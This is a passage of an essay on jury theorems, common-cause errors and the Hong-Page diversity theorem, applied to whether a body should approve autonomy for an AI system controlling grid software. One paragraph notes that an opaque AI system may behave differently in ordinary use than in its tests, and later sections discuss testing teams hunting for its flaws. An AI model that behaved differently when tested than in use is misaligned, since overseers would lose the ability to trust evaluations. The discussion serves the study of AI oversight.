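An expert at 0.8 should therefore have as much weight as about 35 voters at 0.51. The rule gives experts more weight, but it doesn't justify an epistocracy that excludes people whose competence is above one half. Eleven such experts would weigh as much as about 380 of these voters, which could tip a vote among 10,001 people but would almost never matter among millions. The rule favors experts heavily only if the voters' competence is extremely close to one half or below it. Below one half, the weights become negative, and the most accurate method would count each voter's yes as a no.

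Using the rule requires measuring members' competence, and modest errors can lead to the wrong method. If three members' competences are estimated at 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best member alone would be right 70% of the time and a simple majority 67.3%, so the best member should decide. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) calls this the "elitist expert rule". But if the weakest member's competence is really 0.65, the majority is right 71.9% of the time and should decide instead.

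Shapley and Grofman suggest measuring competence from a track record, as one could for people who predict whether the price of gold will rise tomorrow. AI approvals provide far fewer results to score. Even with 20 past decisions with known outcomes, a person with a competence of 0.6 would have a 5% chance of getting 16 or more right and so looking like an expert with a competence of 0.8. If 30 such people applied for the panel, one or two would probably look like experts by luck.

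Where no track record exists, Shapley and Grofman propose having experts rate one another. Grofman and colleagues describe another method, scoring people by how often they agree with the majority. This works if the majority is usually right, but if most members share a misconception, it gives the most weight to those who hold it most consistently.

Exact measurements are not always necessary. In the group of five, many different sets of weights produce the same decisions, so it would be enough to know that two members are much better than the others. An approving body might know that much about its own panel, but it is less likely to know whether millions of voters have an accuracy of 0.51 or 0.49, and the weights change sign between those two values.

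### Approve, refuse, limit or delay

Condorcet's version covers two options, but an approval decision often has at least four. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin 2001) extends the theorem to any number of options under plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, and can still be wrong more often than right.

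Suppose the right answer to the grid request is to limit the permission to security patches. Each voter has a 40% chance of choosing that option, a 30% chance of choosing delay, a 20% chance of choosing refusal and a 10% chance of choosing full approval. Every voter is more likely to be wrong than right, but List and Goodin calculate that the correct option wins 77% of the time with 51 voters and 98% with 301. The advantage shrinks if voters can barely tell the options apart. When the correct option has a 26% chance of getting each vote and the others have 25%, 25% and 24%, it wins only 47.6% of the time even with 1,001 voters.

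A shared misconception does as much damage in a vote among four options as in a two-way vote. If 35% of voters tend toward the correct limit but 40% tend toward refusal, refusal will almost certainly win in a large electorate, even though 35% is well above the 25% who would choose correctly by guessing.

List and Goodin also compared plurality voting with methods that ask voters to rank the options, and concluded that the choice of method makes little difference to accuracy once a group has about 50 members. In one exception among their own figures, with three options and 51 voters, plurality voting selects the correct option 66.6% of the time. The Coombs method, which repeatedly removes the option that the most voters rank last, selects it 77.5% of the time.

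The wording of the options can matter more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people easily miss a correct answer that is very specific, such as a forecast that the climate will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees. A ballot that set "approve security patches at 40 named substations for nine months" against "anything else" would have the same problem. Even if that plan were right, most voters might reasonably think some other plan was better.

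An approving body could instead split the decision into a series of yes-or-no votes, as legislatures often do with amendments. Shapley and Grofman note that the choice of procedure can affect accuracy, and in the grid vote the effect is large. If the 301 voters who found the correct limit 98% of the time were first asked whether the system should get any new autonomy now, those who prefer the limit (40%) or full approval (10%) would say yes, and those who prefer delay (30%) or refusal (20%) would say no. Each voter would be equally likely to say yes or no, so the correct option would have only about an even chance of surviving the first vote.

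## Check whether judgments are independent and the evidence is sound

The jury theorem's conclusion that a majority is almost certain to be right depends on members judging independently. Eleven engineers who have all read the same test report probably don't judge independently, even if they vote by secret ballot and never meet.

### Why secret ballots are not enough

A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other's votes, but it cannot remove common causes, which are factors that shape many people's judgments at once. The most obvious is shared evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others include shared concepts and methods, and even a hot or noisy room.

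Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and stops them from talking to one another. If the available figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will wrongly answer no. They may also make the same error because they rely on the same mistaken theory. Asking another fifty advisers with the same data and training would help little.

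Suppose the simulation in the grid case leaves out a kind of fault that occurs only in extreme cold. Engineers in different cities would see the same clean record, and most would vote to approve. If we later learned that one of them was wrong, we would have reason to suspect the simulation, and so to expect that the others were wrong too.

### Two theorems that allow for common causes

One way to repair the jury theorem is to hold the common causes fixed. Engineers who have all read the same report still differ in private ways, such as how carefully they read it. Once we know what the report says, knowing one engineer's vote doesn't help us predict another's. The conditional jury theorem assumes this weaker kind of independence. It also assumes that all members have the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half whatever the shared facts turn out to be. As in Condorcet's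 version, the majority then becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

The assumption about competence is now too strong. It requires members to be right more often than not even when their evidence is misleading, meaning that it makes most people who rely on it more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that this difficulty is general. We can reasonably assume that engineers are competent across all software approvals, since the evidence is sound in most of them. But the evidence varies across approvals, and this variation correlates the engineers' votes. Within a single approval, the evidence is fixed and the votes are independent, but the evidence may be misleading, so we can't assume competence. A defense of the theorem that averages over many cases to justify competence but fixes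 a single case to justify independence relies on two different kinds of probability.

An observer also cannot easily tell whether the evidence is misleading. In Dietrich's example, an innocent defendant confesses in court to protect the real murderer. An observer can predict that the judges will convict, but only someone who already knew the defendant was innocent could tell that the evidence was misleading them.

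Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a theorem with a weaker assumption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem. Members' judgments must still be independent given the common causes, and members must be equally competent in any one case. But their competence may fall below one half in some cases, provided that a competence of ½ + e is at least as probable as a competence of ½ − e for every amount e. For example, engineers could have a competence of 0.3 on some requests as long as they had a competence of 0.7 on at least as many.

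Under these assumptions larger groups are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but the probability of a correct majority approaches a limit that may be well below 1:

limit = P(p > ½) + ½ × P(p = ½)

Here p is the members' competence in the case at hand. The first term is the probability that the evidence points the right way. The second is half the probability that it is neutral, because a majority with neutral evidence is right half the time. If tests point the right way in 70% of cases, mislead in 20% and are neutral in 10%, the limit is 75%.

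### A limit of 80%

Suppose tests of the grid software mislead with probability 0.2 and are otherwise sound. Each judge is right 70% of the time when the tests are sound and 30% of the time when they mislead. The last column of the table is the average of the two columns before it, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2.

| Number of judges | Majority right, sound tests | Majority right, misleading tests | Majority right overall |
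|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 67.0% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 75.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | just under 80% |

Adding judges makes a correct majority more likely when the tests are sound and less likely when the tests are misleading. The majority cannot be right more than 80% of the time, however many judges there are.

Someone who knew only that each judge is right 62% of the time, and who assumed the judges were independent, would expect a majority of 101 judges to be right about 99% of the time. That estimate is wrong because the judgments are dependent. A second judge is right 66% of the time when the first is right and 55% of the time when the first is wrong. Nobody would notice that difference in a handful of past decisions.

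Greater skill at reading the tests would not raise the limit either. If each judge is right 90% of the time when the tests are sound and 10% of the time when they are misleading, a panel of 11 is right almost exactly 80% of the time, and adding more judges does not help. Judges who read the tests more accurately are also more likely to reach the wrong answer when the tests are misleading.

Learning to recognize a bad report would help. If training raised the original judges' competence on misleading tests from 0.3 to 0.55, a panel of 11 would be right 86% of the time, and a very large group would almost always be right. Condorcet's theorem implies that slightly competent voters need only be numerous, but Dietrich and Spiekermann think education matters more than that, because adding voters can't make up for the cases that voters find misleading.

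They defend deliberation for a similar reason. Many theorists have worried that discussion undermines the jury theorem, because it gives people shared arguments, which are common causes of their votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat discussion as part of the circumstances in which people vote. They judge it by whether it makes people more competent in those circumstances, for example because one engineer mentions the cold-weather fault that the others had overlooked.

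### When one judge does better than many

A larger group can be less accurate than a single judge if the judges' competence is not high more often than it is low. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine judges who face easy and difficult problems equally often. Each judge has a 0.99 probability of being right on easy problems and 0.49 on difficult ones. A single judge is right 74% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 judges is right about 63% of the time. A majority of 10,001 is right only about 51% of the time, because it is practically certain to get the easy problems right and almost certain to get the difficult ones wrong.

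The judges in this example need only a very slight bias on the difficult problems. An approving body could face the same pattern if most requests were routine and the rest involved an unfamiliar kind of failure that people slightly underestimate. Asking one engineer would then work better than holding a referendum, even if the engineer were no more competent than any voter.

Voters' judgments are also not independent when they follow an opinion leader. In a model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Boland and colleagues, each person copies the leader's judgment with probability r and otherwise relies on their own. If the leader is wrong, a follower whose own judgment is right with probability p votes correctly with probability (1 − r) × p. A large group can overrule a mistaken leader only if this probability is above one half, so r must be below 1 − 1/(2p).

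That threshold is 37.5% for experts with a competence of 0.8, but only 2% for voters with a competence of 0.51. If more than 2% of those voters follow the leader, a large electorate will almost always agree with the leader, even when the leader is wrong, so the approving body could learn as much by asking the leader directly.

### What a panel of AI experts may share

Members of an expert panel can come from different universities and still depend on the same evidence. Five members might each cite a different paper, with all five papers relying on one benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems. If the benchmark contains no attacks on a power grid, all five papers leave out that risk.

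A shared employer can have a similar effect even on members with nothing to gain from the decision. People who learned to test AI systems at the same company may look for the same faults and miss the same problems. If the developer ran the trials and wrote the report, every member's vote also depends on what the developer chose to simulate.

AI-assisted evaluation could add a less visible common cause of error. No panel can read 30,000 software changes, so its members might each ask an AI model to look for dangerous ones. If all 11 members use the same model, a kind of fault it cannot detect will pass all 11 reviews, even though they appear to be separate. Using different models would help only if they miss different faults.

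These problems are harder to discover because AI systems are opaque. An engineer who doubts a load test on a bridge can calculate the stresses from the design. In 2025 Amodei wrote that people outside the field are right to be concerned that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that this lack of understanding is nearly unprecedented in the history of technology. Researchers have learned more about AI models since then, but an approving body still cannot establish that a model is safe by inspecting its internals. It has to rely largely on how the system behaves in tests. A system may behave differently in ordinary use, and the body lacks a check like the engineer's that could show that a test was misleading.

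### What voters may share

Few voters would read the test report themselves. Most would rely on parties, news media and, increasingly, chatbots.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a public-opinion research center, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought that AI was developing too quickly. A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found a smaller gap, 71% to 66%. The gap may not really have widened, since the polls come from different organizations. But voters could be taking cues from public figures. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, while leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown.

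When two parties give voters opposing cues and equal numbers follow each, those votes cancel out and everyone else decides the outcome. A cue that both parties' supporters accept is more dangerous, because their votes don't cancel out if it is wrong.

A chatbot could provide that kind of cue, because millions of people from both parties may ask the same model the same question. So far few Americans seem to use chatbots this way, though estimates vary with the question asked. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of adults in an October Pew Research Center survey said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. In Labow's poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

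Some chatbots will recommend a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who was torn over the mayoral primary and asked Claude for strategic options. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass. If the voter took that advice, Claude was her opinion leader in the model's sense.

Chatbots also make mistakes about elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI platforms for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, as was one in ten of ChatGPT's.

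Another test found more errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. In both tests, researchers could look up the correct answers, but it would be much harder to check an answer about an AI system's future fault rate.

For a majority vote, whether chatbots give many people the same wrong answer matters more than how often they are wrong. Suppose that 8% of voters follow a chatbot that is right 86% of the time, while the other 92% judge independently with a competence of 0.51. If the chatbot errs independently for each user, average competence rises to about 0.54 and a large electorate is almost certain to be right. If it gives everyone the same answer, 54.9% of the electorate votes correctly when the chatbot is right, but only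 46.9% when it is wrong. The electorate is then right as often as the chatbot, 86% of the time.

The evidence on whether chatbots share their errors is mixed. The large differences between platforms in Gardner's report suggest that many errors are not common to all of them. But Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, found a source of error that different chatbots could share. The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots often gave incorrect information because they cited inaccurate websites, which also appeared to be partly AI-generated.

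A voter who checks a chatbot's answer against the local newspaper may not get an independent second opinion, because the chatbot may have relied on the same newspaper. In Gardner's report, local and regional news outlets accounted for 17% of the chatbots' citations and national outlets for 10.8%.

People who use AI may not feel any need to check its answers. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, in which using AI appeared to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. The survey did not use a random sample, and people who use AI more may differ in other ways. But if the finding is right, an approving body could not detect misleading answers by asking voters how sure they are.

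### Which body loses more

On a factual question such as the system's fault rate, common causes probably reduce the electorate's accuracy more than the panel's. With full independence, millions of voters with a competence of 0.51 would outperform 11 experts with a competence of 0.8, who are right 98.8% of the time. If both groups instead rely on the same tests, which mislead with probability 0.2, and misleading tests reduce the voters' competence to 0.49 and the experts' to 0.2, the electorate is right 80% of the time and the panel 79.3%. The shared tests lower each group's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

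But voters are also open to influences that may not affect the panel. If a campaign misled most of them in another tenth of all cases, where the tests were sound, the electorate's limit would fall to 70%. Conversely, if all the experts had learned the same false theory of how AI systems fail, voters who had never heard of it might do better. But an organizer can check 11 experts for a shared theory and replace some of them, whereas nobody can choose what millions of voters read.

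A citizens' assembly falls between a popular vote and an expert panel. Its members can question the engineers at length, but they all hear the same witnesses. If the developer supplies every witness, the judgment of 101 attentive members may be no more reliable than the developer's account.

### New kinds of evidence

Improving the tests can do more than adding judges. If the tests misled 10% of the time instead of 20%, the panel of 11 judges, each right 70% of the time on sound tests, would be right 83.7% of the time. That is better than a panel of any size could do with the original tests.

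The approving body could also gather several kinds of evidence and give each to a different group. One group of 11 judges might study the simulated trials, a second the changes that engineers have already reviewed on the real grid, and a third the results of an outside team's attempts to attack the system. Suppose that each kind of evidence is misleading 20% of the time, independently of the others. Each group would then be right 75.3% of the time, and a majority of the three groups would be right 84.7% of the time. If all 33 judges studied only the simulated trials, their majority would be right less than 80% of the time.

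This works only if the three kinds of evidence fail for different reasons. If the outside team attacks the same simulated grid that the developer used for its trials, an error in the simulation can mislead both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an ideal case in which each doctor on a panel runs a separate test on the same patient and votes on that result alone. If each test is more likely than not to be right, and the tests' errors are independent, then adding doctors makes the majority more likely to be right, because each one adds evidence. This independence is hard to achieve because all the tests may use the same faulty method. A panel on AI autonomy could come closer to it by having its members design and run their own tests before they see the developer's report.

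## Test whether a diverse group would out-reason the best experts: the Hong-Page theorem

In the jury theorem, members vote on options that somebody else has written. An approving body may also have to invent options, such as conditions that would make autonomy safe enough to allow, and its members can then improve on one another's proposals. Landemore's argument that ordinary people can out-reason experts relies heavily on a theorem about groups that work this way, which Hong and Page summarize as "diversity trumps ability".

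### Getting stuck in different places

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe a problem as a set of possible solutions, each with a value. In the grid case, a solution might be a complete plan for the permission, specifying which changes the AI system may install, at which substations, and how quickly operators must be able to undo them.

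Each problem solver starts from some plan and looks for a better one in a fixed way. Her perspective is how she represents the plans, and her heuristic is the rule she uses to choose which other plans to consider. A security specialist might see a plan as a list of openings for an attacker and try closing them one at a time. A power engineer might see it as a map of lines and try moving the boundary of the permitted area. Each stops when none of the plans she considers is better than the one she has, even if there is a much better plan she would never think of.

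A group passes its best plan from member to member and stops only when nobody can improve it. Suppose there are four plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Solver A moves from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. Solver B moves from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. At any other plan, each solver stays put.

| Starting plan | A alone ends at | B alone ends at | A and B together end at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
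| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

A second copy of A would add nothing, because it would also stop at 3. B is a weaker solver than A but adds half a point, because B knows how to get from 3 to 4. Hong and Page conclude that a person's value to a group depends on who else is in it, and that a test of individual ability may measure that value badly.

### What Hong and Page proved

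The theorem concerns a finite set of solutions, exactly one of which is best. It makes four assumptions about the solvers:

- No solver ever moves to a worse solution, and a solver who has stopped would not move again if she had another turn.
- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver would move away from it.
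- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

Suppose solvers are drawn at random from this set, with repeats allowed. According to the theorem, with probability 1 there is a group size N₁ and a larger number N such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the best N₁ from a separate draw of N.

A and B satisfy all four assumptions. Suppose each draw is equally likely to produce either of them, and let N₁ be 10 and N be 1,000. The ten random solvers include both A and B 99.8% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.5¹⁰), and then they always reach 4. The draw of 1,000 contains about 500 copies of A, so the best ten are all copies of A and average 3.5. The proof works the same way. For each solution short of the best, a large enough random group almost certainly includes someone who can improve on it. In a large enough pool, the top N₁ are all copies of the single best solver, who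 sometimes misses the best solution.

The random group has to be large enough. If N₁ were 2, it would consist of two copies of B a quarter of the time and do worse than two copies of A.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation. They placed 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had a different one of the 1,320 possible ordered lists of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead, then four steps, then eleven, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. It stops when none of the three points has a higher value. Working as a group, the ten solvers with the best individual scores reached an average of 92.6, while ten random solvers reached 94.5.

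The best ten got stuck at the same points more often because they used similar numbers. When Hong and Page allowed numbers up to 20, the random group's lead grew to about 2.6 points. When they instead doubled the groups to 20 members, the lead shrank to about one point because the top 20 were more varied than the top ten.

### From diversity to numbers

Landemore added a step that she calls "Numbers Trump Ability". She argues that nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody can know whose way of thinking will help. The simplest way to make sure the useful ones are available is to include everyone. Romaniega (2023) quotes her in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* as saying that where the theorem's conditions apply, a random group of people who think differently beats "a bunch of Einsteins". If the whole population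 is too large to deliberate, she would choose representatives by lot instead of electing them.

Her argument from uncertainty is stronger for a parliament, which has to deal with whatever comes up, than for a body that approves grid software, because the organizers of that body already know some of the skills it needs. If one adult in 10,000 understands relay settings, an assembly of 100 people drawn by lot has about a 1% chance of including one of them. It would need about 30,000 members to have a 95% chance. The theorem allows a random group to be as large as necessary, but 30,000 people cannot discuss a plan together, and an organizer could invite a relay engineer instead.

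*Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) reports that Brennan and others have argued that the theorem is compatible with epistocracy, or even supports it. An epistocrat can agree that diversity matters and recruit a large, varied group of competent people. Romaniega makes a similar point by rewriting Landemore's principle: if we are unsure how able people are, we should include everyone above some threshold of ability. This would be a form of epistocracy.

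Landemore replies to Brennan that excluding people achieves nothing, because deliberation filters out bad reasoning and one more uninformed participant will at worst delay the conclusion. She adds that an epistocracy might do better for a while, but will eventually need the people it left out because circumstances will change.

She is right that an extra member can never do harm in the model, but only because nobody in the model ever moves to a worse solution. Suppose a third solver, C, mistakenly believes that plan 1 is better than plan 4. Whenever A and B reach 4, C moves the group back to 1, and the discussion starts over. A and B could outvote C. But if most members shared C's mistake, a vote would settle on 1, and we would again need to know whether members are right more often than wrong.

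Romaniega proves a theorem to show how much depends on this assumption. He compares a group with limited diversity, whose members never make a plan worse, with a group that has a much wider range of approaches but includes one member who makes a mistake about one plan. If a discussion ends whenever one member reverses another's change, the less diverse group always finds the best plan, while the more diverse group sometimes doesn't. Romaniega argues that anyone who draws political lessons from Hong and Page's assumptions would have to explain why his own assumptions, which he finds more plausible, don't support the opposite lesson, though he doesn't claim that his theorem describes real politics.

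### Is the theorem trivial?

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She first showed that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. In her counterexample, four solutions are worth 1, 2, 2 and 3, and anyone who leaves one of the two middle solutions moves only to the other. From there somebody can always move, as the third assumption requires, but nobody reaches a better solution. The theorem needs a further assumption that no two solutions have the same value.

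Page replied that a condition in his 2007 book already excluded her example. Grim, Singer and colleagues accept this in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), but Romaniega objects that the condition Page quoted is not the one printed in the book. The dispute matters little, because the correction is easy and the main result still holds.

Thompson's second objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its assumptions already imply that the best solver sometimes fails and that all the solvers together never do, so everyone together must beat copies of the best one. She also points out that the copies are unrealistic, since ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten people would divide up the work.

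A and B illustrate a trivial result that is still worth knowing, which is that a weaker person who gets stuck elsewhere can be more useful than a second expert who gets stuck in the same place. But the theorem doesn't establish that such a person is usually more useful. Hong and Page open their paper with an employer who tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the top 20 scorers and 20 random applicants. Romaniega notes that the theorem does not cover this choice, because the top 20 applicants are different people, not 20 copies of one person. If the only applicants were one A and one B, the two best applicants would also be the most diverse pair.

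The theorem's assumptions also imply that a large enough random group always finds the best solution and agrees on it unanimously. But Landemore writes that deliberation rarely produces unanimity, so Romaniega concludes that Landemore must give up at least one of the assumptions.

The simulation does compare groups of distinct solvers, so it is better evidence for the employer's choice, but it doesn't illustrate the theorem. Thompson points out that a solver at the second-highest point can improve only if the highest point is within her reach. With numbers up to 20 on a circle of 2,000 points, it is within reach about 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases, everyone gets stuck at the second-highest point, which breaks the third assumption.

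Thompson attributes the random group's success in the simulation to its randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than its diversity. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median random group. But that measure compares lists place by place, so it counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different although they contain the same three numbers. When Grim and colleagues built groups whose numbers covered as much of the range as possible, the groups clearly outperformed random ones. Singer, one of those colleagues, developed the same reply in a separate 2019 paper. This reply answers Thompson's objection well, because a group chosen for its variety of tools is not random.

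Grim and colleagues also cite a 2017 reply by Daniel Kuehn, who argued that Thompson's remaining criticisms do little to undermine the way political theorists use the result. Whether he is right depends on what those theorists claim. The simulation supports the claim that diversity can beat ability, but the claims that it generally does, or that it beats expertise, need further support.

### Lucky solvers and real experts

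Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation on 1,000 random circles. Nine random solvers beat the nine best on 97.6% of them, by about 2% on average, so the result is reliable. But the "best" solvers were not experts in any ordinary sense, because the lists that worked best changed from circle to circle. The numbers 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best lists on one circle, but in none of the best lists on the next two.

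Holman and colleagues compared each solver's performance on one half of a circle with her performance on the other half. Performance on one half explained only about 1% of the variation in performance on the other, so the top solvers had been lucky. The paper compares them to wine judges at the California State Fair. In any one year, about 10% of the judges gave consistent ratings when they unknowingly tasted the same wine several times, but a judge's consistency one year did not predict her consistency the next.

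Both teams therefore changed the problem so that skill could carry over from one circle to another. They assigned random values only to points at intervals around the circle and joined these values with straight lines. Neighboring solutions then have similar values, and a solver who does well on one circle tends to do well on others. When the randomly assigned points were more than about four steps apart, groups of the best solvers scored higher than random groups. The difference was small, for example 76.0 to 75.6 at six steps apart.

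Grim and colleagues suggest that diversity wins only where it is doubtful that the best performers are experts. Holman and colleagues' figures don't quite support this. With random points two or three steps apart, performance on one half of a circle explained over 85% of the variation in performance on the other half, yet random groups still beat groups of the best performers. Diversity can therefore beat genuine skill, even in the version of the model that otherwise favors skill most.

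Other changes to the model also affected the outcome:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Solvers can use a wider range of numbers | Favors random groups |
| All members propose at once and the group adopts the best proposal | Favors random groups |
| Groups have three members instead of nine | Favors the best solvers |

Many of the best groups mixed experts with random solvers. When members took turns on the more predictable problems, groups of experts usually did best if they included one or two random members. When everyone proposed at once, all-expert groups did rather poorly, and mixed groups beat both experts and random solvers on many problems. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives a plausible reason for such results. Members of a diverse group try many different approaches, and although most of these fail, the members are less likely to get stuck at the same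 point.

We may not be able to choose the right body by classifying the grid request as predictable or unpredictable, because we don't know how well the circles of numbers in Hong and Page's models represent either kind of problem. Parts of the request look predictable. Adding one more substation to the permitted area probably changes the risk only a little, and an engineer who has planned one such expansion can plan another. Software faults can be much less regular, because one wrong character may turn a harmless change into a dangerous one. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated and analyzed the models and judged them inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but find that the models provide no reliable evidence about when it does.

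### When the group has to forecast or vote

Hong and Page's model is about searching for a solution. An approving body must also estimate how often the system will fail, and for estimates Page and Landemore use a different result, the diversity prediction theorem. If the group's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, then

(group's error)² = average of (each member's error)² − diversity,

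where diversity is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's. Suppose the system will cause 10 serious faults a year, and two engineers predict 8 and 16. Their average is 12, so the group's squared error is 4. The engineers' own squared errors are 4 and 36, which average 20, and their diversity is 16. As the formula requires, 20 − 16 = 4.

Landemore infers that differences among voters matter as much as their ability. Romaniega objects that we cannot increase diversity while keeping the members' errors fixed, because both depend on the same estimates. If the second engineer had predicted 24 instead of 16, diversity would have risen from 16 to 64, but the group's squared error would also have risen, from 4 to 36. The formula guarantees only that a group's squared error is no larger than the average of its members' squared errors, so it doesn't justify adding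 people to the approving body merely because their estimates differ.

A final yes-or-no vote is a worse fit for the Hong-Page theorem. Weymark's *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* proves that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options. If one option is right and the other wrong, the theorem assumes that somebody is willing to leave the wrong one, and she can only move to the right one. She never leaves the right option either, so she always finds it, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that nobody always does.

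Weymark notes that deliberative assemblies often restrict themselves to two options. If an assembly can only accept or reject the developer's request, Landemore cannot use the Hong-Page theorem to defend its choice. She could still appeal to the jury theorem, despite its difficulties about independence and competence.

Diversity may help with yes-or-no questions for other reasons. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports simulations of groups that choose between two options using several cues, and identifies conditions under which diversity matters more than ability and conditions under which it matters less. Duijf (2026), in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, notes that nobody had systematically studied this trade-off for small groups that deliberate before such a choice, and introduces a model based on members' sources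 of evidence. Neither approach shows that Hong and Page's theorem favors a public vote on AI autonomy.

### Would the group recognize a better answer?

When B moves the group from plan 3 to plan 4, A immediately sees that 4 is better, as if an oracle announced the value of each proposal as soon as somebody made it. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* calls this the "oracle assumption" and argues that it leads Landemore to underestimate how complex political problems are. The paper's own model drops this assumption and still finds benefits in diversity. The paper expects a lottery to realize these benefits better than elections or epistocracy.

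The assumption is reasonable for problems like factoring a large number, where few people can find the factors but anyone with a calculator can check them. It is much less reasonable for an opaque AI system. Suppose one engineer says that a plan with a one-minute undo limit is safer than a plan with human approval at 40 substations. Her colleagues cannot observe how many blackouts each plan would cause over ten years, so they may rely on the same simulation, which may be misleading, or on who argues more confidently.

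The experimental study *The more the merrier?* suggests that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose right answers are hard to demonstrate. It tested groups whose members worked separately, so it cannot show whether discussion would have helped.

Even a demonstrable answer may be hard to communicate. Hong and Page note that their model leaves out communication, and that people with different perspectives may not understand each other's solutions. A machine-learning researcher might not understand a power engineer's diagram of a cascading fault.

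The members must also agree on what makes a plan better. Ana and Ben, who weigh harm to the north differently, may disagree about whether a change is an improvement. More diversity of this kind would not help them find the best plan, because they would disagree about which plan is best.

### Let a varied group look for failures and draft conditions

Finding ways the system can fail comes closer to meeting the model's assumptions. If a tester finds a sequence of harmless-looking changes that together disconnect a city, the others can run it on the simulated grid and see the result without sharing her perspective or trusting her judgment. Each new failure also adds to the list without removing the others, so a weak tester does little harm beyond wasting some time.

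Suppose the approving body can hire five testers. The best available are security specialists who each find 60% of the system's flaws, but they trained together and all find the same 60%. Other candidates, such as control-room operators and relay engineers, each have a 30% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of everyone else.

| Team | Share of flaws found |
|---|---|
| Five specialists | 60% |
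| Five others, each finding 30% | 83% |
| One specialist and four others, each finding 30% | 90% |
| Five others, each finding 5% | 23% |
| One specialist and four others, each finding 5% | 67% |

The mixed team does best at either level of skill, but the others alone beat the specialists only if they are reasonably good. Five citizens with no technical background would probably be closer to 5% than to 30% on software flaws. They might do much better at noticing other kinds of failure, such as the plan letting the system restart a line while a volunteer fire crew is working near it.

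The organizers should therefore choose people for how they search for solutions. The members of a panel drawn from every region and age group may still all have learned to test software the same way. Hong and Page concede that differences in background may lead to differences in thinking, but they distinguish the two and warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust.

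Drafting conditions also suits a varied group, although less well. There are far more than two possible plans, and members can build on each other's suggestions. An engineer might propose limiting the system to security patches, an operator might add that it must never change neighboring substations on the same day, and a hospital manager might ask for a warning before any change that affects the hospital's power supply. Members can test some of these conditions on the simulated grid. They will find it harder to judge whether the finished plan is safe enough, because that depends on failures nobody has thought of.

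When a team searches for a flaw and finds nothing, that is evidence that the flaw is absent, and the evidence is stronger if the team is varied. Suppose the engineers initially think there is a 50% chance that the system has one dangerous flaw. If the five specialists look and find nothing, that chance falls to 29% (0.4 / 1.4). If the team with one specialist and four fairly skilled others finds nothing, it falls to 9% (0.096 / 1.096). These figures depend on how good the testers are, which the organizers could estimate by planting known flaws and counting how many each team finds. However, the planted flaws would have to resemble the real ones, and the organizers cannot plant a kind of flaw they have never imagined.

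## Decide who counts as qualified: the case for and against rule by the knowledgeable

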